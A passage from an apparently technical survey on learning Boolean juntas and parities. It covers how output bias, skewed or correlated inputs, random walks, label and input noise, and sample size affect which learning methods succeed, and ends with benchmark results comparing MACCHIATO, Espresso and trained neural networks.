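| 0.5 | 50% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 25.3% | 2.3% | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 64.1% | 1.1% | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 81.1% | 0.6% | 0.095 |

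The constant guess has an average accuracy of max(q, 1 − q) when the learner knows which output is more likely. At q = 0.1, a method with 90% accuracy may have learned nothing about the inputs. The ceiling on accuracy also rises, because a learner can guess the more common output on rows it has never seen. With 256 examples and eight variables, the ceiling is 96% at q = 0.1, compared with 82% for a uniform table. A benchmark that changes q should therefore report the constant guess's accuracy next to every score.

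Output bias doesn't necessarily make the relevant variables harder to find. At q = 0.1, the squared coefficients are 0.36 times as large, so correlation with the raw labels needs about 2.8 times as many examples. But the variance of the labels shrinks by the same factor, so if the method first subtracts the average label, the two effects roughly cancel.

When a junta has few variables, output bias can also make some of them irrelevant. At k = 5 and q = 0.1, a given variable has no effect on the output with probability 0.82¹⁶, or about 4%. With fair coin flips, the probability is about 0.002%.

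### The side effect of exact balance

A designer who wants a constant guess to score exactly 50% may keep only truth tables with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. This restriction roughly doubles the chance that a given variable has no first-order signal.

A coefficient is zero when the table and the corresponding parity disagree on exactly half of the rows, which is an even number if k is at least 2. The parity of a nonempty set has an even number of 1s, so a table with an odd number of 1s disagrees with it on an odd number of rows, and the coefficient can't be zero. All the zeros therefore occur in the half of tables with an even number of 1s, which includes the balanced tables, and they are twice as common there as they are overall.

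To get the exact probability for balanced tables at k = 5, consider how the sixteen 1s are divided between the rows where a variable is 0 and the rows where it is 1. The variable has no first-order signal if each half gets eight:

C(16,8)² / C(32,16) = 0.276

| k | Chance that a first-order coefficient is zero, all tables | Balanced tables |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.514 |
| 5 | 0.140 | 0.276 |
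| 8 | 0.050 | 0.099 |

At k = 5, roughly four in five balanced tables have at least one variable without a first-order signal, compared with 41% of all tables. Balanced tables are also more likely to have no variable with such a signal. At k = 3, this is true of 8 of the 70 balanced tables (11%), compared with 7% of all tables.

Changing one output in a balanced five-variable table can give seventeen 1s and fifteen 0s, which leaves no zero coefficients. A constant guess still scores only 53% on this table. However, its coefficients can be as small as 1/16, too small to distinguish from zero with a modest sample. Balancing raises the average squared coefficient slightly, from 1/32 to 1/31, so it doesn't weaken the typical signal. Exact balance therefore matters most when a benchmark sorts functions by leap complexity or counts the variables without a first-order signal, and less for accuracy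 on a small training set.

### How skewed inputs reveal a parity

Now suppose the input bits are independent but each has mean μ in ±1 notation. Each bit is then 1 with probability (1 − μ)/2, so when μ = 0.5, a quarter of the bits are 1.

Under uniform inputs, a parity of two or more variables is uncorrelated with each of them. To see what changes, take a parity of k variables that includes x₁. Its mean is μᵏ. Multiplying it by x₁ cancels x₁ and leaves a parity of k − 1 variables, with mean μ^(k−1). The covariance is therefore

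μ^(k−1) − μᵏ · μ = μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²)

At k = 5 and μ = 0.5, the covariance for a relevant variable is about 0.047. It is still zero for an irrelevant variable, so correlation can now be used to distinguish the two.

With 50 inputs and a known μ, Bernstein's inequality shows that about 21,000 examples are enough for correlation to find all five variables with 95% confidence. Gaussian elimination still needs only about 55 and remains much better for parities, but correlation is no longer hopeless.

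The signal depends heavily on both k and μ:

| k | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 − 2/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.047 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 0.0000001 | 0.006 | 0.058 |
| 20 | about 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.000001 | 0.026 |

For a fixed μ, the covariance shrinks exponentially as k grows. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, point out that making the skew depend on k can avoid this. The last column uses their suggestion, with a fraction 1/k of the bits equal to 1. The computation needed to find the variables by correlation is then linear in the number of inputs and polynomial in k.

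### Other functions under skewed inputs

The calculation extends to any junta. A formula from Arpe and Mossel (2008), in *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One*, gives the covariance of f with xᵢ when each input j has its own mean μⱼ:

(1 − μᵢ²) · sum over sets T containing i of f̂(T) · (product of μⱼ over the other variables j in T)

The coefficients f̂(T) are the ordinary ones for uniform inputs. If all the means are zero, only the set {xᵢ} contributes. Otherwise, the larger sets contribute too.

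In Servedio's switch function, x₁ appears only in the terms x₁x₈₈₈/2 and x₁x₃₇₅/2. Its covariance with the output is

(1 − μ₁²)(μ₈₈₈ + μ₃₇₅)/2

When all means are 0.5, this is 0.375, so we can now detect the switch variable x₁ by correlation. But if x₈₈₈ has mean 0.5 and x₃₇₅ has mean −0.5, their contributions cancel and we again can't detect x₁ this way.

Skewed inputs can also hide variables that are visible under uniform inputs. One example is the function that is true when exactly one of three bits is 1. Under uniform inputs, each variable has a first-order coefficient of absolute value 1/4. If each bit is 1 with probability 1/3, the function is true with probability 4/9, and this probability is the same when x₁ is known to be 1. By symmetry, none of the three variables is correlated with the output.

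For uniformly random tables, skewing the inputs usually strengthens first-order signal. Averaging the squared covariance over tables and dividing by the variance of the input gives

(1 − μ²)(1 + μ²)^(k−1) / 2ᵏ

At k = 8 and μ = 0.5, the expected squared correlation between a relevant input and the label is about 3.6 times its value under uniform inputs, so a correlation test needs only between a quarter and a third as many examples. A few rows of the truth table account for most of the data, so the table behaves somewhat like one with 43 rows instead of 256. For the same reason, the labels are less balanced, even though each table entry is still a fair coin flip. Always guessing the more common label is right on about 56% of inputs on average, up from 52.5% under uniform inputs.

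### Almost every product distribution

In a *product distribution*, the inputs are independent and each has its own probability of being 1. Mossel and colleagues prove that under almost every product distribution, every k-junta has a nonzero correlation with each of its relevant variables. A learner can then find the variables by correlation and fill in the truth table, in time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ.

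The proof follows from the covariance formula. For a relevant variable, the sum in the formula is a polynomial in the other means, with at least one nonzero coefficient. Such a polynomial is zero only on an exceptional set of measure zero, so randomly chosen means fall in that set with probability zero. There are finitely many juntas on n inputs, so all their exceptional sets together have measure zero. In the switch function, the exceptional set for x₁ is where μ₈₈₈ = −μ₃₇₅, which is a line in the plane of possible values for these two means.

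However, the theorem guarantees no minimum correlation, and correlations are tiny near an exceptional set. Arpe and Mossel point out that they can be arbitrarily small and that the running time depends heavily on the particular probabilities. For a five-variable parity whose input means are drawn separately and uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5, the median covariance with a relevant variable is about 0.0015. Learning by correlation then takes more than 20 million examples, about a thousand times as many as when every mean is 0.5.

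The theorem also doesn't cover a benchmark that gives every input the same mean, because distributions with equal means have measure zero. For this case, Arpe and Mossel show that for each k, only finitely many values of the common mean can leave some nonconstant k-junta with no first-order signal on any variable. The mean of uniform inputs is one such value, and the exactly-one-of-three function provides another. It isn't clear in general how to decide whether a given mean is one of these values, but a designer with a fixed set of target functions can compute the covariances.

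Randomly shifting the input probabilities can give a minimum signal with high probability. In Chandrasekaran and Klivans's account of earlier work, an adversary picks the probabilities, and each then shifts randomly by up to σ. With bits written as 0 and 1, a relevant variable's covariance with the label is at least δ²σ^(2k) with probability at least 1 − δ. For k = 5, σ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, this minimum is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is too far below the typical value to be much help in choosing a sample size.

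Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach proved in 2020 that ID3, a standard greedy decision tree learner, also learns juntas efficiently under these randomly shifted distributions. ID3's failure on parities under uniform inputs therefore depends as much on the input distribution as on the algorithm.

### Neural networks on skewed inputs

*Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) proves a similar result for neural networks. When each input's mean is drawn uniformly between −η and η, with k and η fixed, a two-layer network learns any k-junta with high probability from about n² examples, whatever the junta's leap complexity.

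In the proof's simplified training procedure, the first layer takes a single gradient step on a large batch while its bias terms stay at random values, and the second layer then trains to convergence. The number of examples needed grows as 1/η raised to a power proportional to k. If η shrinks towards zero as n grows, the advantage disappears, and the worst case returns to about n^(k−1) examples.

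Cornacchia and colleagues trained a network with 512 hidden units on the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, which has leap complexity 3. They trained all the weights together, as people normally do. With uniform inputs, the test error stalled on long plateaus. As they raised η to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, the plateaus faded and training time grew more slowly with the number of inputs. This agrees with the theory, although they tested only one function and its output isn't Boolean.

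A network that is accurate on skewed inputs may not be accurate on uniform ones. Cornacchia and Mossel trained ordinary networks on parities with strongly skewed inputs. The training loss quickly reached zero, but the networks still made substantial errors on uniform inputs. With 100 inputs and μ = 0.5, a training string typically has 21 to 29 ones, while a uniform string typically has 45 to 55, so the network hardly ever trains on strings like those in a uniform test set.

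Even a learner that knows the relevant variables has to see every row of a general truth table. For five variables at μ = 0.5, the row with five 1s comes up once in 1,024 examples, rather than once in 32 under uniform inputs, so an AND of these variables would almost never be true. A stronger skew makes the variables of a parity easier to find but makes the rare rows rarer. If about 5% of the bits are 1, a learner can use correlation to find a five-variable parity among 50 inputs from about 900 examples, but the row with five 1s comes up roughly once in 2.4 million.

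Cornacchia and Mossel avoid this by training the network first on skewed inputs, where it finds the relevant variables, and then on uniform inputs, where it learns the function. They prove that this learns any parity of an even number of variables with computation polynomial in n, and that the exponent doesn't depend on k. The method requires labelled examples from distributions that the trainer chooses, so a fair benchmark would have to allow the same choice for competing methods.

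Skewed inputs can also make training harder. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity from imbalanced inputs in a single gradient update. But in the paper's analysis of chain-of-thought training, where the model learns to compute the parity through intermediate steps, a larger shift in the input distribution always makes the trained model worse, even though the shift reveals information about which variables are relevant. A benchmark could therefore rank the two training methods differently depending on whether its inputs are skewed.

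### Data from several input distributions

A learner with data from k different common means can always use correlation to find at least one relevant variable of a k-junta. Arpe and Mossel prove this from how the junta's average output changes with the common mean r. The average is a polynomial in r of degree at most k, and it isn't constant unless the function is. Its derivative is proportional to the sum of the covariances between the output and the individual inputs. This derivative has degree at most k − 1, so it is zero for at most k − 1 values of r. At least one of the k means must therefore give a nonzero covariance between the output and some input.

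The learner can then split the data on that variable and repeat. For the exactly-one-of-three function, 1/3 is the only probability strictly between 0 and 1 where the derivative is zero, so any second distribution is enough to start.

With fewer distributions, the learner has to search larger sets of variables. Given t distributions, it needs to check sets of up to k/t variables, rounded up. For eight relevant variables among a thousand inputs, a learner with two distributions has to check sets of up to four, and there are about 41 billion sets of four. With four distributions, it only has to go up to pairs, of which there are about half a million.

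The means must also be far enough apart. If neighbouring means differ by at least γ, the running time includes a factor polynomial in γ^(−k). Eight means between −1 and 1 can't all be much more than 0.25 apart, and 0.25⁻⁸ is 65,536. The learner doesn't need to know the means in advance, since it can estimate them from unlabelled data.

A method that uses several input distributions has to know which examples come from which distribution. If a designer pools equal amounts of data with means 0.5 and −0.5, and the target is a five-variable parity, each relevant variable has a covariance of 0.0625 with the label. Pooling also gives each irrelevant variable a covariance of 0.0156 with the label, because the irrelevant variables help identify which distribution an example came from, and this helps predict the label. A method that selects every variable with a nonzero correlation would therefore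 select all the inputs.

### Inputs from a random walk

Juntas can be easy to learn even when each input bit is fair, if the inputs come from a random walk in which each input differs from the previous one in at most one randomly chosen bit. With 50 input bits, a learner that records which flips change the label needs about 230 steps to find all the variables of a five-variable parity with 95% confidence.

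When examples come from a random walk, a junta's difficulty depends on the influence of its variables, as it does when the learner chooses which bits to flip, so parity is easy and AND is hard. The walk's advantage over uniform samples depends on consecutive examples being close together. A bound in *Agnostically Learning Juntas from Random Walks* (Arpe and Mossel, 2008) implies that two inputs about 350 steps apart on a 50-bit walk are independent with probability at least 95%. If a designer keeps only every 350th example, the data are nearly the same as ordinary uniform samples.

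That paper's main result covers labels that no junta fits exactly. The algorithm finds a k-junta whose error is within ε of the best possible, in time polynomial in n, 2^(k²) and ε^(−k). It first collects candidate variables from the large low-degree Fourier coefficients, then tries every set of k candidates and predicts the more common label for each setting of those k variables. The 2^(k²) term grows from about 34 million at k = 5 to about 2 × 10¹⁹ at k = 8.

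For neural networks, *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) proves that the number of steps can grow almost linearly with n for fixed k. The network trains on a *temporal-difference loss*, which compares the change in its prediction between consecutive inputs with the change in the label. For a parity, the product of the label change and the change in an input averages zero for every input, but it varies for relevant inputs and is always zero for irrelevant ones. The gradient reflects this difference in variance.

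The theorem requires every relevant variable's influence to be at least some fixed minimum, and the constants depend on that minimum. Random tables on eight variables easily meet this condition, since each variable's influence is close to one half. But the bound is far from practical, because the number of training steps grows as the eighteenth power of 1/ε, where the probability of failure is proportional to ε.

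In experiments on a parity of five out of 50 inputs, a network trained one example at a time reached high accuracy with random-walk data and the temporal-difference loss. It learned almost nothing from independent uniform inputs, whether it used that loss or the ordinary squared loss. The results were similar for a seven-variable function that combines a five-variable parity with the AND of two other variables.

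The temporal-difference loss may not be necessary, since the ordinary squared loss also learned the parity from random-walk data and sometimes did better. A second theorem in the same work shows that training with standard losses can't benefit from the walk when batches are very large, because averaging over a long stretch of the walk removes the effect of similarity between neighbours. For parities, though, the theorem rules out learning in linear time only when k is above 6 and the batch size exceeds about n⁷, which is nearly 800 billion examples for 50 inputs. It has little bearing on batches of ordinary size, so a benchmark using random-walk data should report the batch size and whether training preserves the order of the examples.

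### Inputs that depend on one another

In most real data the features are correlated, so an irrelevant feature can predict the label. If x₂ agrees with x₁ on 90% of inputs and the label is a copy of x₁, then x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with the label despite having no effect on it.

Chandrasekaran and Klivans solve this problem for *Markov random fields*, distributions described by a graph where each variable is independent of all the others once its neighbours' values are known. To test a variable, their algorithm groups the examples by the values of that variable's neighbours and measures the variable's covariance with the label within each group. An irrelevant variable has zero covariance in every group. In the example above, fixing x₁ makes the label constant, so x₂ no longer appears to predict it.

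The guarantee has several conditions:

- Each variable has at most on the order of log n neighbours, and the junta has at most on the order of log n relevant variables.
- The neighbours' influence on each variable is bounded, so no variable is almost completely determined by the others.
- The individual tendency of each variable towards 0 or 1 includes a small random perturbation.
- The learner knows the graph or first recovers it from unlabelled data.

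Under these conditions, the algorithm learns the junta exactly from independent examples in polynomial time. Like the random shifts for product distributions, the random perturbation makes it unlikely that a relevant variable has a signal of exactly zero.

The guaranteed signal is again very small, about 10⁻¹⁷ with five relevant variables, a perturbation of up to 0.4, an interaction bound of 1 and a 5% chance of failure per variable. Actual signals may be much larger, so a designer can't use the theorem to work out how many examples a benchmark with correlated inputs needs. The designer can instead simulate the chosen distribution and measure the covariance of each relevant variable within its groups.

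## Label noise, input noise and sample size

A parity is one of the easiest juntas to learn from correct labels but, as far as anyone knows, one of the hardest when some labels are wrong. Wrong labels affect the learning of random truth tables much less. Label noise can therefore reverse a ranking of methods even if the target functions, inputs and number of examples stay the same.

### What flipped labels do to correlations

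Suppose each training label flips independently with probability η. In ±1 notation, this multiplies the label by a random sign with mean 1 − 2η. The sign is independent of the input, so the correlation between the label and any parity of the inputs shrinks by the same factor. Detecting a correlation of size c takes a number of examples proportional to 1/c², so label noise multiplies that number by

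1/(1 − 2η)²

This factor is 1.56 at η = 0.1, 6.25 at η = 0.3 and 2,500 at η = 0.49. For majority of five among 50 inputs, single-variable correlation needs 430 examples with clean labels, about 670 at η = 0.1 and about 2,700 at η = 0.3. For a typical random table on five variables, it needs 1,950, about 3,050 and about 12,200. The ratio between the two functions' sample sizes stays the same because label noise multiplies both by the same factor.

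Label noise does more harm to methods that compare pairs of labels. A learner that flips one input bit and checks whether the label changes will see some changes caused only by noise. At η = 0.1, flipping an irrelevant variable appears to change the label 18% of the time. A relevant variable with influence I adds I(1 − 2η)² to the noise-only rate, so the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)⁴, which is 2.4 at η = 0.1 and 39 at η = 0.3. If every query gets fresh noise, a learner that chooses its queries can repeat each one and take the more common answer, but a learner that observes a random walk can't.

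With label noise, even the right set of variables comes with contradictory labels, so exhaustive search has to pick the set with the fewest contradictions rather than reject every set that has one. If the test labels are as noisy as the training labels, a perfect model scores only 1 − η.

### Why Gaussian elimination breaks

Elimination solves a system of equations by adding them together, and every addition also combines their errors. The sum of s noisy labels is correct with probability

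1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2

With 50 inputs, the equation that isolates one unknown typically combines about 25 of the original equations. At η = 0.1, its label is right 50.2% of the time. With 1,000 inputs, it combines about 500, and the probability that its label is right exceeds 1/2 by about 10⁻⁴⁹.

The data still contain the answer. Valiant, in *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas*, points out that a constant amount of noise hardly changes the problem from the standpoint of information, but seems to change the computation entirely. To see this for a parity of five variables among 50, consider a learner that tries all 2.1 million sets of five and picks the parity that agrees with the most labels. A given wrong parity does at least as well as the right one with probability at most

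(1/2 + √(η(1 − η)))^m

Multiplying this by the number of wrong parities shows that 26 clean examples are enough for 95% confidence, compared with 79 at η = 0.1 and 412 at η = 0.3. The search takes too long when n and k are large.

One repair is to guess which labels are wrong, correct them, run a noise-free method and check the result on a few more examples. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) analyses a learner that does this. The approach works well when errors are rare, but with 55 examples and η = 0.1, five or six labels are typically wrong. There are 3.5 million ways to choose five labels and 29 million ways to choose six, so trying them all takes more work than trying every set of five variables.

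Another fix is to add fewer equations together. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, cut each input string into blocks and look for examples that agree on a whole block. Adding two of these examples gives an equation in which that block is all zeros. If we divide 50 inputs into four blocks of 12 or 13 bits, three rounds clear three of the blocks, and each remaining equation combines only eight of the original ones. At η = 0.1, each combined label is right 58% of the time, which is enough to work out the last block. But matching examples are rare, so the procedure can use about 20,000 examples.

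In general, this algorithm needs time and examples that grow as 2 to a power of order n/log n, which is only slightly better than exponential. That small improvement let Blum and colleagues show that the algorithm learns certain noisy parities in polynomial time, although no efficient statistical-query learner exists for them. A method can therefore tolerate noise without relying on averages over single examples.

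### The best running times for sparse noisy parities

When a parity has only k variables and k is much smaller than n, Valiant's algorithm can exploit this by searching for one correlated pair among many strings, as described earlier for clean juntas. Label noise lowers the pair's correlation from 1 to 1 − 2η, so the algorithm needs more examples, but the number of candidate pairs stays the same.

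To avoid comparing every pair, the algorithm randomly divides the strings into groups, adds up the strings in each group, and multiplies the resulting smaller matrices. The correlated pair produces an unusually large entry for its two groups, so the algorithm searches only those groups. The running time is about n^(ωk/3) times a polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η), where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent. *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen, 2015) speeds up the grouping step by using fast matrix multiplication there as well.

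*New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (Beretta, 2025) gives n^(0.8k) as the best known running time. OpenAI's upper bound of 9/4 on ω lowers this to n^(0.75k). *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound in another way. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* describes a later OpenAI preprint that gives 9/4 as the lower bound too. If ω is exactly 9/4, faster multiplication of square matrices can't lower the exponent further or bring the clean-junta algorithm down to the n^(0.5k) that ω = 2 would give.

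At low noise, an older algorithm by Grigorescu and colleagues is faster. According to Valiant, its running time has the noise rate in the exponent. The table shows the power of n for each method.

| Method | η = 0.1 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every set of k variables | k | k | k |
| Grigorescu and colleagues, (1 + 4η²)k/2 | 0.52k | 0.68k | 0.91k |
| Valiant, with ω = 9/4 | 0.75k | 0.75k | 0.75k |

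The ranking of the two faster methods reverses at η of about 0.35. This ranking compares growth rates for large n and k, so a designer can't use it to predict which program will finish first on 50 inputs.

All three exponents are proportional to k, and researchers suspect this is unavoidable. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states the usual conjecture that no algorithm can learn a noisy k-variable parity in time n^(o(k)), where the exponent grows more slowly than k.

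Learning an arbitrary k-junta from noisy labels also takes about n^(0.75k) steps, compared with n^(0.56k) from clean ones. The algorithm for clean labels searches for Fourier coefficients on sets of up to 3k/4 variables and uses elimination for the remaining functions. Elimination fails with noisy labels, so the search has to cover sets of up to k variables. For eight variables among a thousand, ignoring constants, noise raises the number of steps from about 3 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁸.

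A reduction by Feldman and colleagues, which Beretta describes, shows that noisy parities are essentially the hardest noisy juntas to learn. The reduction adds noise to the data that removes all but one of the function's nonconstant Fourier terms, leaving a noisy parity. After enough random attempts, each of those terms has been the one left at least once. A fast learner for noisy parities would therefore also give a fast learner for noisy juntas.

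A random table on eight variables is much easier to learn than this. With a thousand inputs, correlation needs about 22,000 clean examples to detect a coefficient of typical size, 1/16, and about 34,000 at η = 0.1. The computation takes tens of millions of multiplications. Noise therefore somewhat increases the data and computation needed for a benchmark of uniform random tables, but it can make a benchmark of parities infeasible.

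### Networks trained on noisy parities

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates a network's weights using small random batches of examples. Since each update averages over a batch, we would expect label noise to slow training without changing what the network can learn.

In 2022, Barak and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on a parity of three variables among 50, with fresh examples at every step. The network learned the parity even when 49% of the labels were wrong, although training took much longer with small batches and heavy noise. This is good evidence that such networks don't learn clean parities through a hidden form of Gaussian elimination, which would fail at far lower noise rates.

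In their theory, the signal comes from the initial gradients. If a hidden unit starts with weights of +1 and −1, a majority vote of the inputs, some of them negated, determines whether it is active. The gradient on a relevant input's weight is proportional to majority's Fourier coefficient on the other k − 1 variables of the parity. For an irrelevant input, it is proportional to the coefficient on k + 1 variables, which is smaller. With a parity of four among 51 inputs, the first coefficient is 0.0023 and the second is about 16 times smaller. Distinguishing relevant from irrelevant inputs therefore requires estimating the gradients to within about a thousandth, which takes on the order of a million examples. Label noise multiplies both coefficients by 1 − 2η, so the usual noise factor applies.

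During this kind of training, accuracy stays near chance for a long time while the weights on the relevant inputs grow, then rises quickly. A benchmark that stops training early will record a failure for a network that was close to succeeding.

Barak and colleagues trained their networks on an unlimited supply of examples. In 2023, Edelman, Goel and colleagues followed up with fixed training sets and clean labels in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*. For a parity of three among 100 inputs, they varied the number of examples from about a thousand to a million and the width from ten to 100,000 hidden units, with 50 training runs for each combination. Wider networks succeeded with less data. Edelman and colleagues attribute this to luck in the starting weights, because a wide network is more likely to contain a few units that start out well placed to find the relevant variables. In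 some runs, the network fitted its training data long before it did well on test data.

They also prove a lower bound that combines the network's size, the number of training steps, the precision of the gradients and the probability of success. If the network has r parameters and trains for T steps with gradient error τ, it fails on some parity with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

rT / (τ²δ) ≤ C(n,k) / 2

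For 3 variables among 100, the right-hand side is 80,850. A network with 100 parameters exceeds this value in 1,000 steps, however imprecise its gradients are, so the bound doesn't explain failures at this size. For 8 variables among 1,000, the right-hand side is about 10¹⁹.

Even in the easy case, networks need far more data than exhaustive search, which can identify three variables among 100 from 22 clean examples. With 1,000 examples, search would outperform most networks, but with a million, they might be equally accurate.

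More recent work uses label noise to control how reliable a feature is. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies feedforward networks and transformers on inputs made of separate blocks of bits. Each block has its own noisy parity that predicts the same label. A longer block makes the parity harder to learn, and more noise makes it less reliable. With two blocks, an experimenter can see whether a network relies on an easy but unreliable feature when a harder and more accurate one is available.

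### Noise in the inputs

The effect of input noise on a function depends on the function's degree profile. Suppose the label comes from the true input x, but the learner sees a copy in which each bit keeps its value with probability ρ and is otherwise replaced by a fair coin flip. At ρ = 0.9, 5% of the bits are wrong, because half of the replacements match the original.

*Dequantizing Short-Path Quantum Algorithms* (2026) uses a standard fact about this kind of noise, which is that it multiplies a product of d variables by ρ^d on average. Applying it to every term of the Fourier expansion gives the *noise stability*, the correlation between a function's outputs on the true input and on the noisy copy:

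sum over all sets S of ρ^|S| · f̂(S)²

In a uniformly random table, the expected weight at degree d is C(k,d)/2ᵏ. By the binomial theorem, the expected stability is therefore

sum over d of C(k,d) · ρ^d / 2ᵏ = ((1 + ρ)/2)ᵏ

The formula is also the probability that all k relevant bits stay unchanged, since each does so with probability (1 + ρ)/2. If any of them changes, the noisy copy falls in a different row, where the output is an independent coin flip.

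A parity has all its weight at degree k, so its stability is ρᵏ. At k = 8 and ρ = 0.9, this is 0.43, compared with 0.66 for the random truth table. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes large parities as very sensitive to noise. The table compares several functions of eight variables at this noise level.

| Function | Noise stability | Chance that the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
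| AND of eight | 0.99 | 99.7% |
| Dictator | 0.90 | 95% |
| Random decision tree, four levels | 0.81 | 91% |
| Random table | 0.66 | 83% |
| Parity on three, majority on five | 0.60 | 80% |
| Parity of eight | 0.43 | 72% |

The last column also gives the highest accuracy any method can reach when it sees only noisy inputs at test time. An accuracy of 80% is therefore close to the maximum for a random table and impossible for a parity.

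Input noise also changes how much data different methods need. It multiplies the correlation between the label and a parity of d observed bits by ρ^d. At ρ = 0.9, a method that looks at single variables needs 1/0.9² = 1.23 times as many examples as it would without input noise, however many relevant variables there are. A Fourier search that has to find a parity of eight bits needs 5.4 times as many. Label noise would multiply both sample sizes by the same factor.

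For a parity, the two kinds of noise are equivalent. The parity of the observed bits is wrong exactly when an odd number of relevant bits have flipped, which happens with probability (1 − ρᵏ)/2 regardless of the observed values. An input error rate of 5% therefore acts like label noise of 20% for a parity of five variables and 28% for a parity of eight. Adding a little input noise to make a benchmark more realistic also rules out plain Gaussian elimination.

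### Sample size as a hidden choice

Learning a junta means finding the relevant variables and filling in the truth table. For eight variables among a thousand, specifying the variables takes about 64 bits and specifying the table takes 256. Most of the data therefore goes into the table, even though finding the variables takes most of the computation. As *the junta problem* (2009) notes, once the learner has guessed the right subset, it is easy to check the guess and work out the function.

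A learner that knows the variables can fill in each row of the truth table with the more common label among the examples that fall in it. The table below gives sample sizes that are enough to get every truth-table row right with 95% confidence. These sizes don't depend on n.

| Relevant variables | Clean labels | η = 0.1 | η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 210 | 520 | 2,500 |
| 8 | 2,200 | 5,500 | 26,000 |
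| 10 | 10,200 | 25,000 | 122,000 |
| 15 | 440,000 | 1.1 million | 5.3 million |

The clean figures come from the probability that a row is missing from the data. The noisy figures come from a somewhat pessimistic Chernoff bound on the majority vote.

With eight relevant variables and clean labels, benchmarks that use the same target functions can test different abilities depending on the number of training examples. With 200 examples, a benchmark mostly tests how well a method guesses truth-table rows it has never seen. With more than about 2,200, filling in the table is trivial and the score depends on whether the method can find the relevant variables. If the training set contains every possible input string, the method can look up the answer without finding them.

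In Ghoukasian and Kratsios's comparison, Espresso recovered eight-variable tables perfectly from 4,000 clean examples, or about 16 per row. With label noise at η = 0.3, even a learner that knew the eight variables would fill in only about 94% of the rows correctly from the same number of examples.

The same two terms, 2ᵏ and log n, appear in related problems. Beretta reduces the number of examples needed to learn a probability distribution that depends on only k variables from roughly 2ᵏ · log n to 2ᵏ + log n, ignoring factors that depend on k and the accuracy. *Testing Juntas Optimally with Samples* (2025) proves a lower bound of a similar form for deciding whether a function is close to a junta. In both cases, irrelevant variables add to the number of examples needed instead of multiplying it.

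### One parity, several winners

Noise and sample size can change which method wins, for example when the target is the parity of five variables among 50 inputs. The table gives the probabilities that plain elimination and a search over all sets of five variables each find exactly the right ones.

| Label noise | Examples | Elimination | Search over sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 7% | 99.8% |
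| 0 | 55 | 97% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 0.3% | at least 92% |
| 0.3 | 55 | almost 0 | about 1% |
| 0.3 | 420 | almost 0 | at least 95% |

With 30 clean examples, elimination has too few equations to determine 50 unknowns. If it sets the 20 undetermined ones to zero, it is right only when none of the five relevant variables is among them. Search does better because it considers only sets of five variables. With 55 clean examples both methods are reliable, and elimination is faster because it solves one small system instead of checking 2.1 million sets.

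At η = 0.1, plain elimination succeeds only if all 55 labels are correct. But with enough examples, the learner can pick 50 independent equations at random, solve them, test the answer on other examples and start again if it fails. All 50 labels are correct about once in 190 attempts, so elimination is again much faster than search. At η = 0.3, elimination needs about 56 million attempts, and search is faster. At η of about 0.25, the two methods need the same number of attempts, but solving a system takes longer than checking one set, so search becomes faster at a somewhat lower noise rate.

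## Published comparisons read again

Ghoukasian and Kratsios compare their circuit learner, MACCHIATO, with Espresso and with trained neural networks, using only coin-flip tables as targets. Bhattamishra and colleagues compare transformers with LSTMs on random juntas and also on parities, majorities and dictators. Readers can therefore check the transformer comparison against other targets directly, but checking the MACCHIATO comparison takes some calculation.

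### A circuit learner on coin-flip juntas

MACCHIATO works in stages, each limited to K variables. It estimates each variable's influence from pairs of training inputs that differ only in that variable, and keeps the K variables with the highest estimates. It then groups the training examples by their values on those variables, takes the more common label in each group and gives the resulting table to Espresso, which finds a short formula for it. Espresso can choose either output for groups that are tied or empty.

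The next stage repeats this for a new target that is true wherever the current prediction is wrong. Exclusive-or combines the formulas, so each new formula flips the prediction on the inputs where it is true. After at most 20 stages, a separate step compiles the circuit into a neural network with the same output on every bit string.

The table gives the average accuracy over 20 seeds, each with a new target and new data. The trained networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and are optimized with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent.

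| Configuration | Relevant variables / inputs | Examples | K | MACCHIATO, first stage | MACCHIATO, final | Espresso | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 12 | 1,000 | 6 | 70.8% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 6 / 12 | 1,000 | 4 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 8 / 15 | 4,000 | 6 | 70.4% | 83.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 8 / 20 | 4,000 | 6 | 69.3% | 76.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
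| 5 | 8 / 23 | 4,000 | 6 | 60.6% | 60.7% | 100% | 93.2% |
| 6 | 8 / 12 | 500 | 6 | 68.7% | 79.8% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| 7 | 8 / 15 | 500 | 6 | 67.1% | 69.1% | 65.1% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 8 / 15 | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 83.9% | 72.7% |
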